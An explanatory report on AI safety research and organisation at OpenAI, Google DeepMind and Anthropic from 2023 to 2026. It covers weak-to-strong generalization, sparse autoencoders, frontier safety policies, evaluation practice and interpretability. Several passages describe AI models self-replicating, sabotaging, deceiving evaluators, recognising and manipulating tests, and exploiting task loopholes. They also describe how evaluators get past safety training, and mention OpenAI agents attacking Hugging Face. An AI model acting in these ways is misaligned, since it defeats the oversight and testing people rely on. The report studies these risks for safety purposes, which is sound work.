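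Burns and colleagues attribute the student's ability to beat the teacher whose answers it is trained to copy to the large model's earlier training on text, which has already given it most of what it needs. The weak labels only have to show which task is wanted. The student may instead learn to predict the teacher's answers, including the errors.

The experiments used models in the GPT-4 family whose training compute differed by a factor of up to ten million. The student outperformed its teacher in nearly every experiment, but the margin depended heavily on the task.

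| Task | Gap recovered by plain training on weak labels | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions, such as ethics and common sense | More than 20% even with very weak teachers; often above 50% for the largest students | A confidence term: from about 25% to nearly 80% with the weakest teacher and the largest student |
| Chess puzzles (find the best move) | Near zero with the weakest teachers; can exceed 40% when teacher and student are close in size | Training through models of intermediate size |
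| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the text of the answers: 10 to 20 points more |

The confidence term rewards the student for making confident predictions, even where they contradict the teacher's labels. It worked very well on most language tasks but slightly reduced performance when the student was small. In chess, the researchers trained a somewhat larger model on the weak labels, used that model's labels to train a still larger one, and so on. The same method brought only small gains on the language tasks in early experiments and none on the ChatGPT data, and no method worked in every setting.

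The poor result in the last row matters most for safety. The reward model in RLHF has to predict human preferences, and on this task a strong model performed little better than the weak model that supervised it. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models. Several of them had helped build OpenAI's alignment work around RLHF, but the finding supported the case for a team working on other methods.

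They also found that students could get worse with more training. When the teacher was much weaker, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data, as the student began to pick up the teacher's mistakes. Stopping at peak accuracy would have helped, but finding the peak required the correct answers, which a real supervisor would not have. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) later gave a theoretical account of this, deriving limits on the student's error that depend on the teacher's accuracy and calibration. It also warns against training the student too long on weak labels.

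It is uncertain how far the findings apply to people supervising superhuman AI, and Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why their results may look too good. Future models will probably be excellent at predicting what people would say, so they may copy human errors more easily than GPT-4 copied a small model's errors. Also, much of what GPT-4 needed for these tasks was already in text written by people, and superhuman knowledge might be harder to draw out because it wouldn't be in that text.

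One experiment used linear probes, a tool from interpretability. On a subset of the language tasks, a probe trained on the large model's activations and the correct answers averaged 72% accuracy, while training the whole model on the correct answers gave 82%. When the researchers first trained the model on weak labels and then fitted a probe with correct answers, accuracy was 78%. Training on the weak labels, despite their errors, had made the right answer easier to read from the activations, but using this in practice would require a way to fit the probe without correct answers.

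The project needed no human raters, which made it quicker to run than InstructGPT, which used 40 contractors. Anyone with two models could repeat it on a modest scale. However, it required many training runs, some of them on GPT-4, and for those the team depended on its share of OpenAI's chips.

### Sixteen million features from GPT-4

The interpretability group's main paper, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, came out on 6 June 2024, a few weeks after OpenAI dissolved the team. In it, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) thanked Leike and Sutskever for leading the team and David Farhi for supporting the work after they left.

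Earlier sparse autoencoders learned to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features by minimising

(error in reconstructing the activations)² + λ · (sum of all feature strengths)

The second part keeps most features off by pushing them towards zero, but it also weakens the features that should be on, which makes the reconstruction less accurate. Gao and colleagues replaced it with a simpler rule that keeps the k strongest features and sets all the others to zero. If four features have strengths 5, 3, 0.4 and 0.1 and k is 2, the first two are unchanged and the other two become zero. Researchers can then choose the number of active features directly, without trying different values of λ.

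In very large autoencoders, many features also stopped responding to anything during training, which wasted the computing power spent on them. The share of these dead features reached 90% in some of OpenAI's tests. The group reduced it to 7% in its largest autoencoder by using better initial weights and adding a training term that revived dead features. That autoencoder had 16 million features and was trained on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens. One feature responded to phrases about people or things being flawed.

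It is hard to say how much of GPT-4 those 16 million features captured. Gao and colleagues replaced the activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how much worse GPT-4 became at predicting text. The autoencoder scored 98.2% on a common measure, which compares this damage with the damage from removing the layer's activations. Gao and colleagues considered the score misleading, because removing the activations is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction scores well. They preferred to estimate how much computing power it would take to train a language model that predicted text equally well. GPT-4 with the autoencoder in place did about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power.

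Gao and colleagues warn that a feature can seem easier to interpret than it is. Their example is a feature that responds at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that it responds to every "stop" would have scored well on an earlier OpenAI measure, because it covers all the right cases, even though it also covers many wrong ones. OpenAI acknowledged in *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), its plain-language account of the same work, that many features had no clear pattern and that it had no good way to check an interpretation. A full map of a leading model might need billions or trillions of features, and it would still show only which features were present at one point in the model, not how the model computed or used them.

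In June 2024 OpenAI had a better way to build large autoencoders, and it released its code and autoencoders for GPT-2 small, a much older and smaller model. It did not yet have the second step of its 2023 strategy, an automated search that could find a dangerous plan inside a model.

### How the team came apart

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the dismissal and told Altman. The staff revolted, Sutskever wrote that he "deeply regretted" his part in the dismissal, and Altman returned within days. Sutskever and several others who had backed the dismissal lost their board seats. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever never came back to work and had no role in running the Superalignment team after that month, so one of the team's two leaders was effectively gone when the weak-to-strong paper appeared.

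About six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The company set computing budgets every quarter, and teams could ask for extra "flex" capacity between budget meetings. These sources said leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, vice president of research, usually told the team the decision, and Mira Murati, chief technology officer, was among those involved in making it. One source said the shortage held up the team's more ambitious ideas.

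Kahn's sources disagree about when the chip shortage began. Five said access to chips got worse after the board crisis, when the team lost the only person with enough influence to argue for its share. One said the team had been short of chips from the beginning. If that person is right, the board crisis doesn't explain the shortage, and the company may never have intended to spend what the team expected. All spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs or their shares in the company. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, so the account is one-sided.

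Sutskever announced in mid-May 2024 that he was leaving and wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial. Leike, who resigned soon after, was more critical. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities "for quite some time" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He said his team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

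OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. Bloomberg reported that their work would become part of wider research efforts.

### What OpenAI had promised, and to whom

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike in a joint post, thanking him and saying that safety work had to keep improving to match the stakes of each new model. They wanted "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing", strong security, and harmony between safety and capabilities. Kahn took this as a turn away from theory about future models and towards testing the ones under development. The team had mostly published experiments on GPT-4 rather than theory, but the emphasis did change. The 2023 plan had set aside a team to prepare for models that did not exist yet, whereas the post described safety as something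 OpenAI would learn by building and testing each model.

Peter Salib, a law professor, read the dissolution far more harshly. In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (2024), he argues by elimination. People who care about AI risk could hardly find a better place to work on it than OpenAI, so they would leave only if the company had really given up on the work. If the work had become unnecessary, Leike and Sutskever were talented enough to move to prestigious jobs on OpenAI's products instead of leaving. And if the company had merely changed its view of the risk, ten months was too short to justify closing the team.

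His argument is stronger for Leike than for Sutskever, who had tried to remove the chief executive and so had an obvious reason to leave regardless of safety. He also overlooks the possibility that OpenAI still cared about alignment but thought researchers would do it better inside other teams. The reassignment of the remaining staff fits that possibility, but the refusal to give the team chips does not fit it very well, since the shortage came before any reorganisation.

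That summer, five US senators wrote to Altman, asking first whether OpenAI would honour its promise of 20% of its computing resources for AI safety research (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). They cited Kahn's article. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would continue to uphold the promise "over multiple years" (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). He also wrote that OpenAI had always meant the computing power for safety efforts across the company rather than for one team.

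The 2023 announcement partly supports him. In the opening lines, OpenAI introduces the team and promises the computing power to "this effort", which many readers took to mean the team. Further down, OpenAI dedicates the computing power to the problem of superintelligence alignment, calls the team its "chief basic research bet" and says it expects many other teams to contribute. OpenAI therefore never literally promised the whole 20% to Leike and Sutskever.

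But "safety efforts across the company" is broader than the purpose in the announcement. OpenAI had written that the new effort was in addition to its work on the safety of current models and on misuse. If computing power for ChatGPT's safeguards counts towards the 20%, the company can meet its pledge with work it had described as separate. OpenAI also had until mid-2027 to spend the amount, so the team's treatment by May 2024 does not prove that the company broke its literal promise. It does show that the team OpenAI had presented as its main bet could not get computing power when it asked.

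### Who left, and what they had worked on

The departures continued over the summer. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024, told Goldman that about 30 people there had been working on AGI safety and that about 16 were left, a loss of nearly half. He described the departures as people "individually giving up" rather than anything organised.

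Kokotajlo's count covers staff who worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI. It excludes people who worked on the safety of OpenAI's current models, and Goldman notes that the company still had such staff. Some former Superalignment members had moved to other teams where they could continue similar projects, so the end of the team did not by itself reduce the number. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI four months before he gave his estimate, though he still had friends there.

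Kokotajlo's figure is hard to reconcile with Kahn's. If about 25 people remained on the Superalignment team in May, after the two leaders and several others had left, then nearly all of Kokotajlo's original 30 must have been on that team, leaving little room for governance staff such as Kokotajlo himself. He may have excluded some team members whose work he didn't consider AGI safety, or one of the two round numbers may be off by a few people. OpenAI told Goldman it was proud of its safety record, but the parts of its reply that she quotes give no other count.

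Goldman names ten of the people who left, including Sutskever and Leike. For seven of them, published work gives at least a rough idea of what the company lost:

| Who left | Known work at OpenAI | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, Ilya Sutskever | Led the team; co-wrote both of its main papers | Training methods and interpretability |
| Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner | Primary authors on weak-to-strong generalization | Training methods |
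| Jeffrey Wu | InstructGPT, weak-to-strong generalization and the GPT-4 autoencoder | Training methods and interpretability |
| Steven Bills | First author of a 2023 paper on using language models to explain the units of other models | Interpretability |
| John Schulman | Co-founded the company; co-wrote the InstructGPT paper | Training methods |

Jonathan Uesato, Yuri Burda and Todor Markov are not listed as authors on either Superalignment paper, so those papers don't show which kind of work they left. Salib also names Cullen O'Keefe, who worked with Kokotajlo on governance, which is not one of the three kinds.

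Judging by these names, training methods lost the most people. At least three of the ten primary authors on weak-to-strong generalization had left by August, along with both leaders. Of the four main contributors to the autoencoder paper, only Wu is on Goldman's list, so the other three may well have continued their work. However, the list is incomplete. It names ten of the roughly 14 people who left, and it would omit anyone whose departure attracted no attention.

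Goldman does not say where these people went. Leike joined Anthropic in May to lead alignment research, and Schulman followed in August. Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June.

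## The growth of evaluation teams, 2023 to 2026

While the Superalignment team was at work, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each adopted a frontier safety policy. Much of the earlier testing had checked training methods. The policies called for testing every major new model for dangerous abilities, which takes permanent staff.

### Three policies and three teams

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy came first, taking effect on 19 September 2023. The policy (Anthropic, 2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It placed Claude 2, Anthropic's latest model at the time, at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but do not yet pose a significant risk of catastrophe. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse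 or showed early signs of being able to replicate on its own. Anthropic committed to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities.

Paul Christiano, who had left OpenAI in 2021, was developing the idea for such policies with ARC Evals, the testing group at his nonprofit. That group, now called METR, helped Anthropic write its policy and had tested both Claude and GPT-4 before release, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*. Anthropic also had its own testers, the Frontier Red Team, whose early tests covered biological weapons. The policy set thresholds and a timetable for their tests.

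In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit in autumn 2023, OpenAI said it was creating the Preparedness team to deal with severe risks from the misuse of its models. It then published its policy, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), on 18 December. The policy covered four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and models acting autonomously. OpenAI would rate each risk from low to critical. It could release a model only if every rating was medium or lower once safeguards were in place, and could develop it further only if no rating was above high.

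Besides running tests, Preparedness had to keep the ratings up to date, forecast future risks, look for kinds of risk nobody had listed, run safety drills, help arrange outside audits, and report regularly to a Safety Advisory Group with members from across the company.

Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The Frontier Safety team, which ran the company's dangerous-capability tests, led the work. This version contained no firm commitments, because the company considered the science too young for them. It also had to work for a much larger company than the other two policies did, since many Google products use DeepMind's models.

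Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's gives a headcount. In August 2024, Google DeepMind's AGI safety team, which included Frontier Safety, put its size at 30 to 50 people, depending on how its boundaries were drawn. The team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024, so it had nearly doubled (1.39 × 1.37 = 1.90). These figures include interpretability and oversight researchers, so Frontier Safety was smaller by an unknown amount.

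The policies created recurring work for evaluation teams. Anthropic and OpenAI tied their testing timetables to effective compute, a measure that counts better training techniques as if they were extra computing power. Anthropic promised a round of tests at every fourfold increase and also every three months. OpenAI promised one at every doubling, in a passage quoted in the blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. If a new model has 64 times the effective compute of the last one, Anthropic's compute rule requires three rounds of tests and OpenAI's requires six.

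### One evaluation, from threat to decision

Anthropic's 2023 test for autonomous replication illustrates what a round of evaluation involves. The threat is a model that spreads to other computers, gathers resources and keeps itself running without human help. Anthropic worked with ARC Evals to list the basic abilities a model would need to do this, wrote tasks to test them, and defined what would count as success. The threshold was a 50% success rate across the tasks.

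Anthropic designed its tests to trigger below the level that worried it, aiming for a sixfold safety margin in effective compute. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 60 units of effective compute, so that the tests trigger at 10. A model that is tested at just below 10 units and passes will next be tested at just below 40, still short of 60. Training can continue while the evaluators work, but they have to finish before effective compute grows by another 50%.

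Most of the skill goes into elicitation, which means drawing out the model's full ability. A model may fail because it can't do the task, or because the testers gave it a poor prompt or the wrong tools. Anthropic counted a model as ASL-3 if someone could bring out the ability with further work costing less than 1% of the original training cost. Evaluators therefore had to try fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task), better prompts and extra software before concluding that a model lacked the ability. They also had to get past the model's safety training, since a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. OpenAI planned to test versions fine-tuned for the particular misuse, and to rate all four risks both with and without safeguards.

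When the Alignment Research Center and Anthropic ran an earlier test of this kind on a model similar to Claude 2, the model came out below ASL-3. Training could continue until the next round. A model that reached the threshold would have set off a longer procedure:

| Finding | What Anthropic committed to do |
|---|---|
| The safeguards for the next level are ready | Switch them on, then continue training |
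| The safeguards are not ready | Pause training and study how serious the risk is |
| The study finds the test was too cautious | Write new tests and update the policy before continuing |
| The study finds the model is close to the next level | Define that level and put its safeguards in place before continuing |
| The model has already passed the next level | Lock down the weights and decide whether to delete them |

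A bad result thus creates far more work than a good one, and much of it falls to the people who ran the test.

### What a hundred failures prove

A model that fails every attempt may still succeed occasionally. If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

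(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 100 failures, then, the true success rate could still be about 3%. That sounds low until one considers a user who can keep trying:

| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still plausible | Chance of at least one success in 50 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
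| 10 | 26% | Nearly 100% |
| 100 | 3% | 78% |
| 300 | 1% | 39% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

The number of attempts an evaluation needs depends on the threshold. A few attempts can show that a model falls short of Anthropic's 50% threshold, because a model that succeeded half the time would fail five times in a row only 3% of the time. Showing that a model almost never succeeds takes hundreds or thousands of attempts.

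Someone also has to check the failures. In a hypothetical evaluation with five tasks and 100 attempts at each, a person spends an hour on every failure to make sure that a broken tool or a refusal didn't cause it. If every attempt fails, one round takes 500 hours, or about twelve weeks of one person's time. Three rounds during training take 1,500 hours. Lowering the bound from 3% to 1% triples this to 4,500 hours, more than two years' work for one person on one threat and one model.

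Even then, the bound holds only for the prompts, tools and model version tested. A hundred runs with one prompt reveal little about what an attacker with a better prompt could achieve. Anthropic acknowledged in its policy that nobody could yet determine a true upper limit on what such models can do. Computers can easily repeat an attempt, but looking for a better approach took experienced people, who had no formula for deciding when to stop.

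### Where the evaluators went

Google DeepMind published a suite of dangerous-capability tests in 2024, which it considered the broadest available at the time. The tests covered persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, and a model's ability to spread by itself and to reason about itself. The company ran them on Gemini 1.0, Gemini 1.5 and Gemma 2, a smaller model whose weights anyone can download. It thought the results for Gemini 1.5 were enough to rule out extreme risk with high confidence. That conclusion depends largely on how well the testers had drawn out the model's abilities, which is hard for outsiders to judge. Google DeepMind's researchers also helped evaluators at OpenAI by contributing tests to that company's public collection.

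At that time, much of Google DeepMind's frontier safety work took place inside ASAT, its AGI Safety and Alignment Team. By July 2026, this work had expanded to "a huge number of teams across Google", according to *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026). New versions of the policy help explain the expansion. Version 2 described more clearly the security measures and safeguards for each level of dangerous capability, and added a section on misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers never intended. Version 3 added harmful manipulation, and version 3.1 added a tier of less severe risks with lighter requirements. The company's report on Gemini 3 Pro drew on ASAT's tests of stealth and situational awareness, and on other teams' work on manipulation and cyberattacks.

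This makes a headcount hard to interpret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 12 of ASAT's 40 people worked on Frontier Safety in 2024, and that two years later four of them are left, while 100 people on other Google teams each spend a fifth of their time on it. A count of ASAT alone would fall from 12 to 4, a count of everyone involved would rise to 104, and a count based on working time would rise to 24. Even 24 would be too high for evaluations alone, because Frontier Safety also includes safeguards and security.

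A similar arrangement at OpenAI led to a public dispute. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July 2026 and assigned risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff on existing teams. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Constantin admitted that she should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. She also noted that nobody disputed this division of the work and that nobody seemed to have lost a job.

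Who combines the evidence therefore matters more than whether Preparedness still exists. In 2023 OpenAI made one team responsible for combining the evidence on all the risks into reports for the Safety Advisory Group. Jain may now do this with her research leaders, but it is unclear from OpenAI's reply whether anyone else works on it full time. Depending on the account one accepts, a count of the Preparedness team in August 2026 could be zero even if every evaluator was still running the same tests.

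### From what a model can do to what it tends to do

The 2023 policies mostly concerned capability. Anthropic defined ASL-3 by a model's underlying knowledge and abilities, whether or not its safety training stopped it from using them. This was a sensible place to start, because a model that can't sabotage anything poses no sabotage risk, whatever goals it might have. Once a model is capable of sabotage, the company has to show instead that the model won't attempt it, or that someone would catch it in time.

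Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.1, allows for this change. It covers AI systems that companies rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive systems, including those used to build the next model. Anthropic expects that developers can at first argue that such AI systems could not do serious damage unnoticed. As that argument gets harder to make, it expects them to rely more on monitoring, restricted access, and evidence that the models have no tendency to deceive or sabotage. Showing that a model has no such tendency requires propensity tests.

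Finding a rare tendency by reading conversations by hand would take far too many people, so both companies have automated much of the work. With Anthropic's tool, Petri, a researcher describes a situation in plain language. One language model, the auditor, then talks to the model under test, playing the user and simulating any tools. Another language model scores the conversation for behaviour such as deception. A small team can test many situations this way and concentrate on the worst-scoring conversations.

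Google DeepMind built its own tool, Gram, on Petri. Gram focuses on sabotage, uses more realistic situations, and runs automated checks to find what caused the bad behaviour. Shah and Farquhar think these changes make the results more useful for decisions. Their team also builds "honeypots", real situations from a model's deployment that give it a chance to do something a model without hidden aims would be very unlikely to do. They guess that honeypots would miss a very competent schemer but might catch an early, clumsier one.

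Shah and Farquhar write that a project on alignment evaluations is usually "either important or tractable, but not both". Automated audits are tractable, but Shah and Farquhar aren't sure these audits matter for the worst risks. A test that could expose a model deliberately hiding its aims would be extremely important, but nobody knows how to build one. Anthropic also acknowledges in its policy that models may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate testing.

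This is two researchers' judgement about their own field, but the arithmetic supports their doubt about automated audits. If 3,000 audits find no sabotage, the upper bound on the sabotage rate is 0.1%, provided the scoring model misses nothing and the audits resemble real use. A company whose employees gave AI agents a million tasks a month could still see up to 1,000 of them sabotaged. More audits would lower the bound but wouldn't help with a model that recognises when it is being audited. Automation reduces the staff needed for the tests that are easiest to run, but the most important tests need researchers who can work for a long time without a usable result.

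### How long testers get

Launch dates have sometimes left evaluators little time. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's staff and outside testers were getting days for evaluations that had previously taken months. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

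That reply is plausible for repeated attempts, which computers can run in parallel overnight. It is less convincing for elicitation, where a tester needs to see why one approach failed before trying the next, so twelve people may not be able to do twelve weeks' work in one week.

In November 2026, after its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI described the opposite effect. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that new requirements were slowing releases and that the company had held back a model, GPT‑6.1 Astra. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before release to customers. OpenAI is again describing its own conduct, but delaying a flagship model is expensive and easy for outsiders to notice, so this claim is more credible than a general assurance that testing is thorough.

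### New rules and more evaluators

The policies have become stricter in some ways and looser in others. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reduced the tracked risks from four to three and dropped persuasion. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added manipulation to its policy. Its policy therefore required tests for a danger that OpenAI's did not, so the number of evaluators working on a risk is a poor guide to how serious it is.

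Anthropic also dropped its unconditional promise to pause. It argued that if it paused alone, the least careful developers could set the pace, and it now commits to delays only in certain cases, such as when it clearly leads in developing highly capable models. It also no longer tries to specify future tests in advance. For example, one threshold covers AI that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress. No fixed set of tasks could easily establish either, so Anthropic's experts have to argue from many kinds of evidence.

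This has increased the amount of writing. Under version 3.1, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering what its models can do, how they behave, how well the safeguards work, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must explain how that model changes the analysis. Roughly once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. Anthropic must get an outside review of a report's substance only if a model has reached the threshold for automating AI research and the report's public version leaves out information that readers would need to judge the risk.

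At OpenAI, much of the demand came from a single model, Astra. An initial assessment found that Astra might be critical for cybersecurity, so the company gathered more evidence and ran further tests. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. This was OpenAI's first critical rating, and it required stronger safeguards, which staff then had to test. The company was already rewriting its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

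Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, developers should have to document why it is safe to do so. Ideally, they would write a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. Evaluators would then have work throughout training as well as before a release.

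Laws have added further reporting requirements. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. It has sections on reporting about models, input from outside experts, and assessing the framework itself. California's act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but it does not require an audit. The EU code goes further and generally expects independent evaluators to test the models that pose the greatest risks.

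Outside assessment also takes a lot of people. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, partly to meet its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the agreements include access to unreleased models, source code, training data and OpenAI's researchers. Apollo alone is sending six people for four months, or two person-years of work, to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of firms but argued that their access falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had pledged in September.

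Outside assessment also takes up some of OpenAI's staff time, because its researchers have to give the assessors data and answer their questions. A count of OpenAI's safety staff will not include the six people from Apollo.

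## Anthropic's investment in interpretability, 2023 to 2026

A model that recognises a test can pass it without being safe, so Anthropic hopes to get better evidence by looking inside the model. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay, Amodei compares questioning a model about its honesty with asking people whether they are terrorists, because the answers may be of some use but nobody should rely on them. He recalls that the founders made interpretability central to the company's direction from the start. An undated Anthropic hiring notice, *Research Manager, Interpretability*, calls it "one of Anthropic's core research bets on AI safety", though the number of staff working on it looks fairly small.

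### How many people

In June 2024 the interpretability team had 18 members, according to Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024). The company wanted to hire at least five senior engineers and two managers, which would have brought the team to 25 or more. Anthropic has published no comparable figure for any other date.

Anthropic's total staff is easier to track. The news site The Information reported that the company grew from 85 employees to 300 during 2023, and in May 2026 it put the total at around 3,000. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi cites a figure of about 5,300 for 30 September 2026 from the prospectus Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public.

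| Date | Interpretability team | All employees |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2023 | No figure | 85 |
| December 2023 | No figure | About 300 |
| June 2024 | 18 | No figure |
| May 2026 | No figure | About 3,000 |
| September 2026 | No figure | About 5,300 |

If Anthropic still had only 300 employees in June 2024, the team made up 6% of them. The company was growing fast, so the true share was probably lower. The team would have needed 318 people to make up 6% of the staff in September 2026.

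People often say the interpretability team has about 50 members, but that figure has no published source. If it is roughly right for September 2026, the team had almost tripled in two years but made up only 0.9% of the company.

Author lists don't reliably show how many people work on interpretability. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) has 20 authors, all at Anthropic. The list omits team members who were busy with other projects and includes people better known for alignment work, such as Evan Hubinger. Another author is Jeff Wu, apparently the Jeffrey Wu who co-wrote OpenAI's GPT-4 autoencoder paper and later left OpenAI. Anthropic may therefore have gained some of the interpretability experience that OpenAI lost in 2024.

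Amodei says Anthropic also invests in interpretability startups, but he gives no amount. A headcount of Anthropic's own team doesn't reflect this spending either.

### From one layer to thirty million features

In 2023 and 2024, the team devoted much of its work to dictionary learning, using sparse autoencoders to find a set of features that combine to reproduce a model's activations. In October 2023 it extracted a large number of features from a single-layer language model, according to Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a model with only 512 units in which one combination of units seemed to represent God.

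Although the model was tiny, the team had by then recorded 100 billion activations of about a kilobyte each, or 100 terabytes. The team had to shuffle them, because an autoencoder trained on activations in their original order can learn patterns that come only from the order.

At first the team split the shuffle among many jobs, each of which read the whole dataset to pick out its share of the shuffled output. This took hours, and later days. The team then began shuffling in passes. In each pass, every job reads only its own part of the data, shuffles it and divides it into smaller piles. The passes continue until each pile fits in one machine's memory. In Anthropic's example, a job can hold 100 gigabytes and writes 100 piles, so each pass makes the remaining shuffles a hundred times smaller. Two passes can handle 10 terabytes and three can handle 1,000, so 100 terabytes needs three.

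With jobs of that size, the old method would need 1,000 jobs to write out 100 terabytes. If each job read all of it, together they would read 100,000 terabytes, compared with 300 for three passes.

The team also had to show people what the features meant. For each of millions of features, it searched 100 million tokens of text and saved the tokens that activated the feature most strongly, plus ten times as many chosen at random from all those that activated it. The random examples are useful because a feature can look clear in its strongest examples and vague in the rest. Researchers also need to see how the feature responds to the surrounding words. Because the examples were scattered across the dataset, the team built another series of jobs to collect the examples with their context.

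The earlier work on superposition needed relatively little engineering. By June 2024, Anthropic expected engineering to be one of the main bottlenecks in interpretability, which is why most of its planned hires were engineers. Team members often switched between research and engineering, so even an exact headcount would not show how many people did each.

In May 2024 the team published results for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model several orders of magnitude larger than the one from 2023. The team found more than 30 million features, about twice as many as OpenAI reported for GPT-4 a few weeks later. When the team strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations, which showed that the feature influenced what the model wrote. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case the team had found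 at most about 3% of them.

### Circuits and an auditing game

A feature shows that a concept is present but not what the model does with it. The team studied that through circuits, which are groups of features that act on one another. Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature for Dallas triggers one for Texas, which together with "capital" triggers Austin. The team studied how Claude Haiku 3.5 plans and reasons in several steps, and whether its written reasoning matches the computation behind it.

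This research resembles experimental biology. On the O'Reilly podcast *Generative AI in the Real World*, team member Emmanuel Ameisen explained that researchers look for parts of a model that activate in a given situation, turn one off, and see whether the behaviour stops. They found that models often settle on what to write several tokens ahead, although they produce only one token at a time. When Claude writes a rhyming poem, for example, it plans the rhyme in advance.

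By April 2025 the team had found only a small number of circuits, all by hand, and Amodei expected a model to contain millions. If each circuit took one working day to trace, which is an assumed and probably optimistic figure, 18 people would need about 220 years to trace a million. The team was looking for ways to automate the search.

Anthropic also ran an auditing game to test whether interpretability could help diagnose a faulty model. One team deliberately gave a model a hidden flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several other teams tried to work out what was wrong. More than one succeeded, and Amodei reports that some of them used interpretability tools productively.

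The game shows that people can find a planted flaw, which was not obvious beforehand. It is weaker evidence for the value of interpretability, because the phrase "some of them" suggests that other teams found the flaw without it. The players also knew there was a flaw to find, whereas an auditor of a new commercial model doesn't know whether there is one and so can't tell when to stop looking.

### Amodei's case for going faster

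Amodei's essay starts from the fact that developers set up a model's training, but the mechanisms behind its behaviour emerge from that training instead of being written line by line. As a result, nobody can reliably predict how a model will misbehave, or rule out that it will. Proving that the danger is real is just as hard, because researchers can't observe a model thinking about power. The debate therefore relies on theoretical arguments that some people find compelling and others laughable. Amodei says he sympathises with both reactions.

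He makes a similar argument about misuse. Companies can only find jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards, one at a time. If they could see what the model knows and how it decides to answer, they might block all of them systematically. Interpretability could also win them business, because lenders can't use an opaque model where the law requires them to explain a mortgage decision.

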